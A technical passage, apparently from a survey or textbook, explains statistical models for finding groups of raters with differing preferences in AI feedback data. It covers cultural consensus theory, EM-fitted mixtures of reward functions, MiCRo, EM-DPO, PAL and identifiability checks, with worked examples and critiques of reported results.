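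Real embeddings are much longer. Gürkan and Suchow used 300 numbers for words and names, 512 for faces and 768 for jokes. One of their datasets has leadership ratings for 293 people, and they used 235 of those people for fitting. Each group has more weights than that, so many sets of weights would fit equally well. The researchers use ridge regression, which keeps weights close to zero unless the ratings support larger ones.

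The predictions depend on the embeddings containing relevant information. When Gürkan and Suchow shuffled the embedding values among the people rated, the model could no longer explain any of the variation in leadership ratings. If an embedding captured the topic of a reply but not how respectful it was, the model could not represent two groups that disagree about respect.

Embeddings also reduce the need for raters to judge the same items. A key that is a function of the text could, in principle, be estimated from raters who judged different replies, as those in PRISM did. Such a key is close to a reward function, but the model learns it from scores and adjusts for each rater's rating habits.

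### Letting the data influence the number of groups

Anders and colleagues have to fix the number of groups before each fit. Gürkan and Suchow estimate it with the other parameters, using a Dirichlet process as the prior for the group shares. One way to construct this prior is to break a stick of length 1 repeatedly, without end. Each break removes a random fraction of the remaining stick, and the length removed is the next group's share. The fractions come from a $\text{Beta}(1, \alpha)$ distribution, whose average is $1/(1+\alpha)$. With $\alpha = 1$, the average shares are 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on. With $\alpha = 4$, they start at 0.20, 0.16 and 0.13, which spreads raters over more groups.

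There are infinitely many possible groups, but a finite set of raters occupies only some of them. In practice, the researchers limit the number of groups to save computing time. The model then estimates which groups have members, and it can leave groups empty if the ratings do not support them.

The prior still favours some counts over others. Under a Dirichlet process with $\alpha = 1$, the prior expected number of occupied groups is about six for 210 raters and about nine for 5,000. This number keeps growing with the sample, even if the new raters come from the same population. An inferred count therefore reflects the prior as well as the ratings, and needs separate checks before anyone treats it as a fact about the population.

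The full model is slow on large datasets, so Gürkan and Suchow also derive a faster algorithm that assigns each rater outright to one group:

1. Put all raters in one group and fit a single key.
2. Move each rater to the group whose key has the highest correlation with the logits of that rater's scores.
3. Fit a new key to the members of each group.
4. Find the rater in each group who has the lowest correlation with its key. If the correlation is below a chosen threshold, start a new group with that rater's own answers as its key.
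5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 until every rater is above the threshold.

The algorithm comes from letting the variation within groups shrink towards zero, so membership probabilities become all-or-nothing assignments. The same step turns a mixture of normal distributions into k-means, a standard clustering method.

Stretching or shifting a rater's scores doesn't change their correlation with a key. Ana's and Ben's scores both correlate perfectly with group 1's key, so the algorithm would keep them together. Cleo's correlation is −1, so she would start a new group. A careless member of group 1 could also start one. If the threshold is 0.5 and a distracted rater's correlation with the right key is only 0.4, the algorithm puts that rater in a new group, as if they held a different view. The full model can instead keep the rater in group 1 and estimate a low competence. An analyst who needs the faster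 algorithm should therefore look closely at very small groups and try several thresholds.

### Results on 40 datasets

Gürkan and Suchow tested the full model on 40 sets of ratings. Thirty-three were first impressions of computer-generated faces, such as how trustworthy or old they look. The others covered leadership, jokes, the healthiness of foods, and risks. They fitted the model to about 80% of the items in each dataset and predicted the ratings of the rest. The table gives $R^2$, the share of the variation in ratings that a model explains, for some of these datasets.

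| What people rated | $R^2$, one key | $R^2$, several keys | Groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leadership | 0.31 | 0.35 | 7 |
| Jokes | 0.27 | 0.27 | 12 |
| Healthiness of foods, lay people | 0.52 | 0.56 | 2 |
| Healthiness of foods, experts | 0.43 | 0.43 | 2 |
| Faces: trustworthy | 0.29 | 0.34 | 8 |
| Faces: age | 0.40 | 0.42 | 2 |
| Faces: long hair | 0.26 | 0.55 | 7 |
| Average of all 40 datasets | 0.33 | 0.41 | 4.82 |

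Most of the improvement over ordinary CCT came from the embeddings. Without them, a model can only predict an average answer for a new item, and $R^2$ was close to zero on nearly every dataset. Allowing several keys raised $R^2$ on 38 of the 40 datasets, by an average of 0.08 across all 40. The typical prediction error fell from 0.22 to 0.20 on a scale from 0 to 1.

The model found more than one group in every dataset, but the groups did not always improve its predictions. For jokes, it divided 5,000 raters into 12 groups and predicted ratings of new jokes no better than a single key did. The groups may reflect quirks of the jokes people had already rated, or differences in taste that the embeddings don't capture.

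A large improvement doesn't establish a difference in values either. The biggest gain in the 40 datasets was for ratings of whether a face has long hair, where using seven groups raised $R^2$ from 0.26 to 0.55. Raters probably differed in where they think "long" begins, or in whether they used the slider to answer yes or no or to indicate the exact length, rather than in their beliefs about hair length. If one stretch and one shift per rater don't capture such differences, the model can represent them as separate keys. The same could happen if raters scored how "harmful" or "political" a reply is.

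### What fixing the raters' habits does

Gürkan and Suchow also removed parts of the model one at a time, a procedure called ablation. They used the leadership dataset, in which 210 people rated how effective leaders and other people are. To remove a habit, they gave every rater the same value for it.

| Version of the model | $R^2$ | Groups |
|---|---|---|
| Full model | 0.35 | 6 |
| One key for everybody | 0.31 | 1 |
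| Scale habit fixed | 0.31 | 1 |
| Shift habit fixed | 0.25 | 2 |
| Competence fixed | 0.23 | 10 |
| Item difficulty fixed | 0.24 | 8 |

The same ratings produced from one to ten groups, depending on which differences the model allowed. Even the full model's count varied, from six here to seven in the main results.

The ten groups are the easiest result to explain. If every rater has the same competence, the model can't attribute erratic scores to low competence. It can fit them better by giving some of these raters a separate answer key, so differences in care or knowledge appear as differences of opinion. The model's predictions also became much worse, which suggests that the additional groups did not represent stable views.

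When the model ignored scale habits, all the groups merged into one. This result is more surprising, because such a model ought to find too many groups, separating people who use the ends of the slider from people who stay near the middle. Gürkan and Suchow suggest that accounting for these habits may be important for detecting differences between groups. That is possible, since differences in how people order the leaders could become clearer once the model has removed differences in how widely they spread their scores.

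But the adjustment seems too small to have such an effect. Across all raters in the study, the standard deviation of the logarithm of $a_i$ was only 0.08, so a typical rater stretched or compressed the scale by about 8%. If leadership raters were similar, six clearly distinct views should still have appeared without the adjustment. The software may also have settled on a different solution that fits nearly as well, which is plausible because Anders and colleagues warn that the model becomes harder to fit as groups are added. And the groups add little predictive power, since six keys explain only four percentage points more of the variation than one.

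These results show that an analyst can't predict whether habits will create or hide groups, but they come from one dataset, so they can't show how often either happens. It makes sense to fit the model with each habit fixed and then free, from several starting points, and to report how the groups change. If a group disappears after a small change in how the model handles scale use, developers shouldn't train a language model to serve that group's values.

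### Four groups in American opinion about AI

In a follow-up, *Exploring Public Opinion on Responsible AI*, Gürkan and Suchow (2024) applied the Dirichlet process version, without embeddings, to a survey of 2,105 American adults. The polling company Morning Consult ran the survey in September 2021, more than a year before ChatGPT's release. Respondents answered 62 questions on four-point scales about AI's harms and benefits, which uses are responsible, how well regulated it is, and whom they trust to oversee it.

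The model found four groups, with 1,217, 504, 218 and 166 members. The table shows their answer keys for the items on which they differed most, so it makes the groups look further apart than they are overall. In the keys, 0 is the most negative answer about AI and 1 is the most positive.

| Item | Group 1 (58%) | Group 2 (24%) | Group 3 (10%) | Group 4 (8%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Concern about less personal interaction | 0.30 | 0.77 | 0.01 | 0.89 |
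| Smarter technology as a likely benefit | 0.11 | 0.55 | 0.03 | 0.93 |
| Automating manufacturing jobs as a responsible use | 0.18 | 0.75 | 0.02 | 0.94 |
| Trust in colleges and universities to set standards | 0.35 | 0.82 | 0.02 | 0.97 |
| AI's role in threats to democracy | 0.50 | 0.67 | 0.04 | 0.96 |

Every group except the fourth was strongly concerned about a lack of transparency in how AI systems make decisions, so a developer could act on that concern without deciding which of those three groups to favour.

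Groups 3 and 4 are the hardest to interpret. On these items, one has answers very close to 0 and the other close to 1, and Gürkan and Suchow report that they are consistently the most negative and the most positive groups across the survey. Their members may sincerely fear or welcome nearly everything about AI. But the same keys could come from people who tend to choose one end of a scale, because a habit shared by a whole group becomes part of its key.

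The four-point scale makes this problem worse. If an analyst places the four options at 0.01, 0.33, 0.67 and 0.99 and converts them to logits, the step from the lowest option to the next is about 3.9, while the step between the two middle options is only 1.4. Moving from "somewhat" to "very" concerned therefore changes a person's data far more than moving from mild concern to mild unconcern, so the model can fit the data much better by separating people who choose the ends from people who don't. A model designed for ordered categories avoids these arbitrary distances. Kloft and colleagues describe one, the latent truth rater model, which earlier researchers applied to seven-point ratings of whether English phrases are grammatical. Adding questions on unrelated subjects would also help, since a person who chooses the ends there too probably does so out of habit.

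Ordinary latent class analysis identifies subgroups and estimates how likely the members of each are to give each answer. Gürkan and Suchow undersell it when they argue that their method is an improvement because latent class analysis cannot identify the beliefs that members share. CCT adds an attempt to separate those answers from competence and scale use, but it is doubtful that the attempt succeeded for groups 3 and 4.

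The groups had little connection with age, gender or place of residence. Negative views were slightly more common among government employees, people earning over $100,000 and non-Christians. Demographics also revealed little about the groups in the leadership data. Gürkan and Suchow attribute this to the variety of views people encounter on social media and in their personal networks, but neither study tested that explanation.

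The weak link between the latent groups and demographics doesn't confirm that the members of each group share values, because careless raters and people who favour the ends of a scale could also be spread across ages and regions. Respondents' written reasons for their answers, or their choices between actual replies, would be better evidence.

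## Fitting a mixture of reward functions to comparisons

Raters who choose between replies give no numerical scores, so the models for rating scales do not apply to their answers. Latent class analysis, which Lazarsfeld introduced for surveys, handles choices directly. Replacing one part of it produces a mixture of reward functions.

### From latent classes to rewards

A latent class model for yes-or-no questions has a share $\pi_k$ for each group and a probability $p_{kj}$ that a member of group $k$ answers "yes" to question $j$. It assumes that answers are independent within a group. If $x_{ij}$ is 1 when rater $i$ answers "yes" and 0 otherwise, the probability of the rater's whole set of answers is

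$$P(x_i) = \sum_{k=1}^{K} \pi_k \prod_j p_{kj}^{x_{ij}} (1-p_{kj})^{1-x_{ij}}.$$

In the car-free streets example, the questions could be whether the rater prefers P to R, R to Q, and P to Q. A member of group 1 says "yes" to all three with probability $0.881 \times 0.881 \times 0.982 \approx 0.762$, and a member of group 2 almost never does. With group shares of 0.6 and 0.4, about 46% of raters answer "yes" to all three.

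This model estimates every probability separately, which becomes impractical with many replies. A hundred replies to one prompt form 4,950 pairs, and each group would need a probability for every pair. The Bradley–Terry model replaces these probabilities with $\sigma(r_k(A) - r_k(B))$, which needs only 99 reward differences per group. If the reward is a function of the text, the model also covers replies that nobody has compared. But the analyst has to assume that each group's preferences fit on a single scale.

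The idea is older than language models. *Exploring Re-inforcement Learning via Human Feedback under User Heterogeneity* (Shashidhar, Mishra and Kotecha, 2026) cites a latent class model of choice that William Greene and David Hensher published in a transport journal in 2003.

Suppose rater $i$ makes $n_i$ comparisons, and in comparison $j$ prefers reply $w_{ij}$ to reply $l_{ij}$. The likelihood, which is the probability of all the recorded choices, is

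$$L = \prod_{i=1}^{N} \sum_{k=1}^{K} \pi_k \prod_{j=1}^{n_i} \sigma\big(r_k(w_{ij}) - r_k(l_{ij})\big).$$

The product over $j$ is inside the sum over groups, so all of a rater's comparisons come from the same group. Fitting the model means finding the shares and reward functions that maximize $L$. This would be easy if we knew each rater's group, because we could fit an ordinary reward function to each group separately.

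### Expectation–maximization step by step

EM, the algorithm that Dawid and Skene used to estimate error rates, works around the missing labels. For a chosen number of groups, it runs as follows:

1. Choose starting shares and a different starting reward function for each group.
2. Calculate each rater's probability of belonging to each group:

$$\gamma_{ik} = \frac{\pi_k \prod_j \sigma\big(r_k(w_{ij}) - r_k(l_{ij})\big)}{\sum_{m} \pi_m \prod_j \sigma\big(r_m(w_{ij}) - r_m(l_{ij})\big)}.$$

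3. Set each group's share to the average of $\gamma_{ik}$ over all raters.
4. Refit each group's reward function to everybody's comparisons, giving those of rater $i$ the weight $\gamma_{ik}$.
5. Recalculate $\log L$. Stop if it has risen by less than a small threshold, and otherwise return to step 2.
6. Repeat the whole procedure from other starting values and keep the solution with the highest likelihood.

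The true shares and rewards of the running example illustrate step 2. Before any choices are seen, the odds that a rater belongs to group 1 are $0.6/0.4 = 1.5$. A rater in group 1 is $0.881/0.119 \approx 7.4$ times as likely to prefer P to R as a rater in group 2, so observing that preference raises the odds to 11.1 and the probability of group 1 to 0.917. If the rater also prefers P to Q, the odds rise by another factor of 55, and the probability reaches 0.998.

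A rater who prefers both P and Q to R remains at 0.60. Preferring Q to R is 7.4 times as likely in group 2, which exactly cancels the evidence from the preference for P over R. This rater seems to dislike compromises, but neither group does, so the model can only treat one of the two choices as a chance departure from the group's preference.

In step 4, a rater with a probability of 0.917 counts as 0.917 of a rater when we refit group 1's rewards and as 0.083 of a rater for group 2. The new reward function for group $k$ maximises

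$$\sum_i \gamma_{ik} \sum_j \log \sigma\big(r_k(w_{ij}) - r_k(l_{ij})\big),$$

which is the usual Bradley–Terry objective with weights. Liu and colleagues show that if the reward is a weighted sum of features of the text, fitting it is a logistic regression on the differences between the two replies' features. EM then only has to run a weighted version of that regression for each group. The features often come from a language model, and the 7-billion-parameter version of LLaMA supplies 4,096 of them. Each group therefore has thousands of coefficients to estimate, and small groups need a penalty that keeps the coefficients from growing too large.

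The next table shows EM on the running example. It assumes that a very large number of raters have each made all three comparisons, so sampling error is negligible. EM starts with equal shares and with rewards at half their true size.

| Round | Group 1's share | Group 1's rewards for P, R, Q | Group 2's rewards for P, R, Q |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0.500 | 1, 0, −1 | −1, 0, 1 |
| 1 | 0.589 | 1.84, 0, −1.84 | −1.55, 0, 1.55 |
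| 2 | 0.593 | 2.04, 0, −2.04 | −1.87, 0, 1.87 |
| 3 | 0.596 | 2.04, 0, −2.04 | −1.94, 0, 1.94 |
| True values | 0.600 | 2, 0, −2 | −2, 0, 2 |

An exact round of EM never lowers the likelihood, so a very small increase is a sensible signal to stop. If the reward functions are neural networks, step 4 can only improve them by a limited amount in each round. They may also memorise the training comparisons, so the likelihood of comparisons left out of the fit is worth checking too.

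### How EM goes wrong

Starting values matter because EM only improves the likelihood from where it begins and can miss the best fit. It fails most clearly when all groups start with the same reward function. Every rater's choices are then equally likely under each group, so the probabilities in step 2 equal the shares, and step 4 fits the pooled reward function to every group. Later rounds leave this fit unchanged, however strongly the raters disagree.

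A less obvious failure is stopping at a local optimum, a solution that no small change improves even though a better one exists. If the population has three groups, for example, one fitted group may cover two of them while the other two fitted groups split the third. EM can't easily leave such a solution, because moving raters one at a time would make the fit worse before it got better. Running EM from many starting points helps, and reporting how many runs reach the best solution is informative.

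Having many comparisons per rater helps to separate the groups, but it can also keep EM near a bad starting point. Suppose that under the starting rewards, each of a rater's choices is only 1.1 times as likely in one group as in the other. After 67 choices, the median number in Community Alignment, the odds in favour of that group have risen by a factor of about 590. EM would then assign the rater to a group with near certainty in the first round, when its reward estimates are still poor. Multiplying the likelihoods also exaggerates the evidence when a rater's comparisons are near-duplicates, because they are not independent.

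A group can also shrink to almost nothing, because losing raters reduces its share, which lowers everyone's probability of belonging to it. Another kind of collapse occurs when a group contains only a handful of raters who always choose alike. Larger reward gaps always make their choices more probable, so the group's rewards grow without limit unless the model is fitted with a penalty on large rewards.

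Groups are numbered arbitrarily, and renumbering them leaves the likelihood unchanged, so a model with four groups has 24 equivalent numberings. Averaging two runs without matching their groups can therefore produce meaningless results. In the running example, averaging rewards of 2, 0 and −2 with rewards of −2, 0 and 2 gives zero for every reply.

Some methods place each rater entirely in the most probable group instead of using fractional weights. This is faster but can distort the estimated group shares. Suppose the raters in the running example have compared only P with R and R with Q. About 21% of them make choices that leave their probability of being in group 1 at 0.60. Placing all of these raters in group 1 would raise its estimated share from 60% to 68%.

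### Assigning raters or single judgements

The likelihood above assigns each rater to a group. Some models instead treat each judgement as a separate draw, which moves the product outside the sum:

$$L' = \prod_{i=1}^{N} \prod_{j=1}^{n_i} \sum_{k=1}^{K} \pi_k\, \sigma\big(r_k(w_{ij}) - r_k(l_{ij})\big).$$

This version doesn't need rater codes, but it can't use the fact that several judgements came from the same person. For the rater who prefers both P and Q to R, a model of single judgements gives the choice of P over R a 92% chance of coming from group 1, and the choice of Q over R only a 17% chance.

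That may be appropriate when people apply different criteria at different times. Someone might want a short reply about a programming error and a detailed one about a medical symptom. But $\pi_k$ is then a share of judgements, and a "group" is a criterion that anyone might use. Modelling even a single respondent's choices can require several criteria. *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (2026) describes fitting mixtures of Bradley–Terry models to language models' choices. Mixtures with more than one ordering often predicted a model's choices not used in fitting better than a single ordering did.

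### MiCRo: weights that depend on the prompt

Shen, Yao and colleagues (2025), in *MiCRo*, assign single judgements and let the weights vary with the prompt $x$:

$$P(A \succ B \mid x) = \sum_{k=1}^{K} \pi_k(x)\, \sigma\big(r_k(x, A) - r_k(x, B)\big).$$

A small neural network called the router computes $\pi_k(x)$. The reward functions are all linear in the same features, which come from an existing reward model with 3 billion parameters that stays fixed. The router and the reward functions are trained together by gradient descent on the likelihood instead of EM.

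The method adds a penalty that pulls the weights towards equality, which reduces the risk that one reward function will take over. The weights are therefore not estimates of how common each preference is, and a minority preference is likely to receive more than its actual share.

In a second stage, the router learns from context about what the user wants, such as a request for clear and easy-to-follow instructions. This stage needs only 50 labelled pairs per criterion. For each pair, the researchers raise the weights of the reward functions that predicted the choice well, then train the router to reproduce the new weights.

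The data contained ratings of replies on several criteria but no groups of raters. HelpSteer2 has five criteria, including helpfulness and verbosity, and RPR has nine, such as scientific rigour and humour. Shen and colleagues turned each criterion into comparisons by counting the reply with the higher rating as preferred. They then mixed the comparisons without labelling them by criterion, so a pair might appear once with the clearer reply as the winner and once with the more creative reply as the winner. They dropped ties and excluded pairs from training when one reply was better on every criterion. This left 23,500 training comparisons from HelpSteer2 and 5,800 from RPR.

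The table gives the average accuracy across criteria in predicting which reply has the higher rating.

| Method | Help in choosing between criteria | HelpSteer2 | RPR |
|---|---|---|---|
| One reward function | None | 76.3% | 65.9% |
| Mixture with fixed weights | None | 76.0% | 78.4% |
| HyRe, an ensemble reweighted for each criterion | 16 labelled test pairs per criterion | 73.3% | 68.2% |
| ARMO, a larger model | Over 500,000 detailed labels in training | 71.1% | 84.0% |
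| MiCRo with the trained router | Context and 50 labelled pairs per criterion | 78.3% | 82.2% |
| MiCRo, best reward function for each criterion | Chosen on the test pairs | 81.1% | 92.1% |

MaxMin-RLHF, a method for protecting minority groups, uses the mixture with fixed weights. MiCRo with the trained router beats that mixture on both datasets, but part of the improvement comes from giving MiCRo context that the fixed mixture can't use. The last row is optimistic because it reports the best of five or ten reward functions, chosen on the same pairs used to measure accuracy. Some RPR criteria had fewer than 65 test pairs.

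The individual reward functions are stronger evidence that the mixture found real structure. On RPR, six of the ten favoured creativity and storytelling and usually chose the wrong reply for clarity, scientific rigour and factual accuracy. Three others did the reverse. One of them was right on every clarity pair but only 33% of creativity pairs. The tenth did reasonably well on most criteria. Without labels, the mixture had found a major conflict between criteria, although it did not find nine separate criteria. Shen and colleagues report that accuracy fell with too few reward functions and was fairly stable with too many.

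Pooling labels to train a single reward function hurt accuracy most when the labels contradicted one another. A single function trained on RPR predicted RPR's test pairs with 65.9% accuracy, while one trained on HelpSteer2 reached 77.5% on the same pairs. MiCRo trained on HelpSteer2 reached 81.3%. The gap between MiCRo and a single function was smaller when both were trained on preference-700K, a much larger and more varied collection, with accuracies of 81.1% and 80.0%.

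Shen and colleagues also prove that a single Bradley–Terry model has an unavoidable error when groups differ, but their argument applies equally to a mixture with no information about who is judging. When raters in the running example compare P with Q, the best prediction without such information is a 59.6% chance of choosing P, whichever model produces it. The average loss, measured as the negative logarithm of the probability given to the actual choice, is 0.67. Knowing each rater's group would reduce it to 0.09. A mixture can achieve that reduction only if it learns something about the rater from earlier choices, or about the user's wishes from the context.

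### EM-DPO: fitting language models directly

An earlier method assigns whole raters and skips the separate reward functions. Chidambaram, Seetharaman and Syrgkanis (2024), in *Direct Preference Optimization With Unobserved Preference Heterogeneity*, combine EM with direct preference optimization (DPO). In their method, EM-DPO, each group has its own language model $\pi_k^{LM}$, and its reward for reply $y$ to prompt $x$ is

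$$r_k(x, y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi_k^{LM}(y \mid x)}{\pi_0^{LM}(y \mid x)},$$

where $\pi_0^{LM}$ is the language model before this training and $\beta$ sets how strongly the method discourages moving away from it. A reply has a high reward for a group if that group's model has become more likely to write it.

The EM steps are otherwise the same. The algorithm calculates each rater's probability of belonging to each group, sets each group's share to the average of its probabilities, and trains each group's language model by DPO with the comparisons weighted by $\gamma_{ik}$. Because there is one language model per group, every round trains several models unless they share some parameters. Chidambaram and colleagues also describe a way to combine the finished models into one.

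The derivation assumes that the prompts a rater sees do not depend on the rater's group. Random assignment would guarantee this, but PRISM's raters chose their own subjects, so their prompts may indicate which group they belong to. MiCRo's weights can reflect a link between prompts and groups, but the same weights could also arise from people applying different criteria to different prompts.

In a revised version of the paper, Chidambaram and colleagues tested EM-DPO on simulated raters. They generated 1,500 training raters from survey results in Britain, Indonesia, Mexico and Pakistan. Each rater answered 32 questions with probabilities matching their country's survey answers, and a randomly chosen alternative was used as the rejected reply. For each country, the researchers reported the result from the fitted language model that suited it best, so they did not have to match group numbers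 to countries.

| Method | Average accuracy | Average reward margin |
|---|---|---|
| One model trained by DPO | 73.0% | 1.03 |
| Raters clustered first, then one model per cluster | 73.3% | 1.11 |
| EM-DPO | 73.5% | 1.38 |
| Separate models trained with the true countries | 74.0% | 1.11 |

These are simple averages over the four countries. The reward margin is how much higher the preferred reply's reward is than the rejected reply's, on average. Chidambaram and colleagues emphasise EM-DPO's large margins and suggest that it found structure within the countries. It might have, but a model can also widen its margins by becoming more confident without predicting better. The accuracy figures support the second explanation, since EM-DPO was only half a percentage point more accurate than a single model. There was little room for improvement, because even knowing every rater's country added only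 one point.

Chidambaram and colleagues acknowledge that the results depend on the starting values and that EM may converge to a saddle point, such as the one where all groups start out identical. They start from groups found by k-means clustering to reduce this risk. *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (2025) objects that EM adds considerable complexity and lacks guarantees, and that identifying the groups requires additional assumptions.

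### PAL: each rater as a blend

Both of these methods use a fixed set of separate reward functions. Chen, Rege and colleagues (2024), in *PAL*, instead place every rater somewhere between a few shared prototypes. PAL builds on the ideal point model from psychology, in which a person prefers whichever option is closer to an imagined perfect one. Rater $i$'s ideal point is a weighted average of $K$ prototype points $p_k$:

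$$a_i = \sum_{k=1}^{K} w_{ik}\, p_k, \qquad w_{ik} \ge 0, \qquad \sum_k w_{ik} = 1.$$

A weight $w_{ik}$ of 0.5 means that the rater's preferences lie halfway between two prototypes, whereas in EM a $\gamma_{ik}$ of 0.5 means that we don't know which of two groups the rater belongs to.

Suppose P, R and Q lie at 1, 0 and −1 on a line, with prototypes at 1 and −1. A rater who weights the prototypes equally has an ideal point of 0, the position of the compromise R. If the logistic function converts differences in squared distance into probabilities, this rater prefers R to both P and Q with a probability of about 0.53. In the two-group mixture, that probability is 0.10 for any rater, because neither group favours R. PAL can therefore represent moderates without giving them a separate group.

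The method starts with random prototypes and weights and adjusts them by gradient descent, along with a neural network that learns which differences between replies matter. For a new rater, the prototypes and the network stay fixed, so a few comparisons are enough to estimate that rater's weights. In one version of PAL, the prototypes also depend on the prompt.

Chen and colleagues obtained their best results on data with built-in groups. In one experiment, simulated users had an interest such as art, literature or mathematics and agreed only with statements that matched it. Accuracy approached 100% when the number of prototypes matched the number of interests and users had answered enough questions. In another experiment, they added colour filters to pairs of images to simulate two groups with different tastes. At the strongest setting, PAL predicted 95.2% of choices, against 75.4% for a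 single reward function.

The gain from using several prototypes almost vanished on TL;DR, a dataset in which real raters compared summaries of Reddit posts. Accuracy was 59.3% with one prototype, 59.7% with five and 59.5% with ten. Chen and colleagues attribute this to how researchers collect such data. The TL;DR raters followed a strict rubric, and the project kept only those who agreed sufficiently with the researchers. That is good reason to expect little variety, but the result is equally compatible with preferences that vary in ways a few prototypes don't capture. In a separate simulation, PAL did worse with several prototypes than with one when each user had supplied too few comparisons.

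Shashidhar and colleagues also looked for groups among the TL;DR raters. They trained a language model with a list of 16 numbers for each of 21 raters, split the raters into two clusters by these numbers, and fitted a reward model to each cluster. The two models predicted 53.2% and 52.7% of choices correctly, compared with 52.1% for a pooled model. All three were only slightly better than chance, and the researchers did not compare their clusters with random splits of the same raters. Community Alignment would be a fairer test for both methods, since its raters chose among replies designed to differ.

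### Adding competence and response bias

None of these mixtures allows for differences in care between raters. As in CCT, a model that ignores such differences may explain careless answers by inventing another group. The likelihood can include them if we change the probability of a single choice. For a member $i$ of group $k$ who sees reply A before reply B, it could be

$$P_{ik}(A \succ B) = D_i\, \sigma\big(a_i\,[r_k(A) - r_k(B)] + b_i\big) + (1 - D_i)\, g_i.$$

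Competence $D_i$ is the chance that the rater answers from the group's preference instead of guessing. Sensitivity $a_i$ describes how sharply the rater distinguishes replies with similar rewards, $b_i$ is the rater's bias towards the first reply, and $g_i$ is the chance of picking the first reply when guessing. The model has no parameter for a habit of giving high scores because that habit affects both replies equally. The average of $\log a_i$ has to be fixed within each group, since doubling every member's sensitivity and halving the group's rewards would leave the probabilities unchanged.

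With $D_i = 0.5$, $g_i = 0.5$ and otherwise neutral habits, a rater who prefers P to R belongs to group 1 with probability 0.77 instead of 0.917. If the rater also prefers P to Q, the probability rises to 0.91 instead of 0.998. Careless raters therefore have less influence on the estimated rewards, because their choices are weaker evidence of which group they belong to. The only extra step EM needs to fit this model is to estimate the probability that each choice was a guess.

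Estimating all four rater parameters would require a lot of data. Low competence and low sensitivity both make choices less consistent, but a rater who guesses will sometimes get even obvious comparisons wrong, while one with low sensitivity will mainly struggle with close ones. Telling the two apart therefore requires both obvious and close comparisons. Randomising the order of replies and repeating some questions also helps. A few dozen choices per rater may support only two parameters, one for consistency and one for the leaning towards the first reply.

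*RE-PO* (2025) adds a form of rater competence to a single shared reward function. If the shared reward function assigns probability $p$ to a choice, a rater with reliability $\eta_i$ makes that choice with probability $\eta_i p + (1-\eta_i)(1-p)$. A rater who guesses at random half of the time has a reliability of 0.75. EM estimates the probability that each recorded choice is correct, then sets each rater's reliability to the average of these probabilities over that rater's choices.

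This is reasonable for mistakes, but it can badly misrepresent disagreement about values. In the running example, group 2's rewards are exactly the reverse of group 1's. The model would therefore fit the data perfectly with group 1's rewards as the shared truth, a reliability of 1 for everyone in group 1, and a reliability of 0 for everyone in group 2. Unless reliability is kept above one half, each choice of Q over P by a member of group 2 would count as evidence that P is better.

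A model with several reward functions and different reliabilities would avoid this, but no one appears to have fitted one to feedback on language models' replies. *RE-PO* models reliability but not groups, while EM-DPO and MiCRo model groups or criteria but leave out reliability. *Exploring Public Opinion on Responsible AI* combines competence, response bias and several answer keys, but applies them to survey questions about AI. *Carefully Considering Culture* also uses survey answers, and estimates competence with a single answer key.

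A combined model would still have to distinguish careless raters from members of a small group. Gürkan and Suchow's leadership data showed that a model can substitute one explanation for the other. If an analyst allows only two groups, the model may assign low competence to people with a coherent third view. Repeating questions offers some protection, because a rater who gives the same unpopular answer each time probably isn't guessing.

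## Checking that the data can identify the groups

EM returns groups, shares and rewards for any dataset, even when several quite different sets of groups would fit the data equally well. More data of the same kind doesn't fix this. Running EM from different starting values may reveal the problem, but working out beforehand what a given kind of data can establish is better.

### Asking each rater twice

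In the car-free streets example, the 59.6% majority for P over Q could come from two camps or from a population in which every rater is undecided and picks P with probability 0.596. One comparison per rater can't tell these apart. Saravanan, Salla and Kota (2026), in *What Does Disagreement Mean?*, prove that any test based on such data is wrong at least half the time for one of the two populations.

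Asking each rater twice does separate them, provided that the second answer doesn't depend on remembering the first. A member of group 1 chooses P both times with probability $0.982^2$ and Q both times with probability $0.018^2$. For group 2 the two probabilities swap. The share of raters who repeat their answer is therefore

$$\text{two camps: } 0.982^2 + 0.018^2 \approx 0.965, \qquad \text{undecided: } 0.596^2 + 0.404^2 \approx 0.518.$$

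Even 20 raters are enough to choose between these two explanations. If we choose the camps explanation when at least 16 of the 20 repeat themselves, we will be wrong less than 1% of the time, whichever explanation is true.

Saravanan and colleagues turn this into a general measure. If P counts as +1 and Q as −1, the covariance between a rater's two answers to the same question equals the variance of raters' underlying leanings. It is 0.89 for the two camps and 0 for the undecided population. It is also twice the difference between how often two different raters disagree (about 48% in both populations) and how often one rater contradicts themselves (3.5% in the camps). The repeated questions can be a small addition to an ordinary dataset.

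A high covariance shows that raters' disagreements are stable, but not that the raters form two camps. Suppose 56.1% of raters always choose P, 36.8% always choose Q and 7.1% toss a coin each time. Each pair of answers would then be exactly as frequent as it is with the two camps. Asking a third time would separate the two cases in principle, but the share choosing P all three times would be 57.0% with the coin-tossers and 56.8% with the two camps, so detecting the difference would take a very large sample. Raters can also be stable for reasons unrelated to values, such as always picking the reply on the left.

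When raters must choose, a 50–50 split could come from two camps, from weak preferences, or from people who have no preference or find the replies impossible to compare. Repeated questions separate the camps from the other two cases. Saravanan and colleagues show that distinguishing weak preferences from missing ones requires letting raters decline to choose.

### Counting unknowns

Asking a rater different questions can largely replace asking the same question repeatedly. With two groups and $p$ yes-or-no items, the unknowns are one group's share and each group's probability of answering "yes" to each item, for a total of $1 + 2p$. The frequencies of the $2^p$ possible answer patterns add up to 1, so the data provide $2^p - 1$ free proportions.

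Two yes/no items give only three independent proportions, but a two-group model has five unknowns, namely one group share and each group's rate of answering "yes" to each item. For example, suppose each rater compares P with R and R with Q. One group contains 60% of raters, who answer "yes" to each item 88.1% of the time, and the other contains 40%, who do so 11.9% of the time. Two groups of equal size with "yes" rates of 94.9% and 20.3% on each item would produce the same frequencies for the four possible pairs of answers, so these data can't determine the group shares.

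With two groups, three yes-or-no items give seven proportions for seven unknowns, which is enough to identify the groups in nearly all cases. But having at least as many proportions as unknowns does not guarantee that the groups can be identified. *Identifiability of parameters in latent structure models with many observed variables* (Allman, Matias and Rhodes, 2009) describes a case, found by the statistician Leo Goodman, with three groups and four yes-or-no items. The data give 15 proportions for 14 unknowns, yet infinitely many sets of parameters fit them equally well, because the proportions that the model can produce vary in only 13 independent ways.

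Allman and colleagues give a condition that is always sufficient, based on a theorem by the mathematician Joseph Kruskal. Divide the items into three bundles and count the possible answer patterns in each. If a count exceeds the number of groups, $r$, replace it with $r$. The model is generically identifiable if the resulting numbers, $c_1$, $c_2$ and $c_3$, satisfy

$$c_1 + c_2 + c_3 \ge 2(r+1).$$

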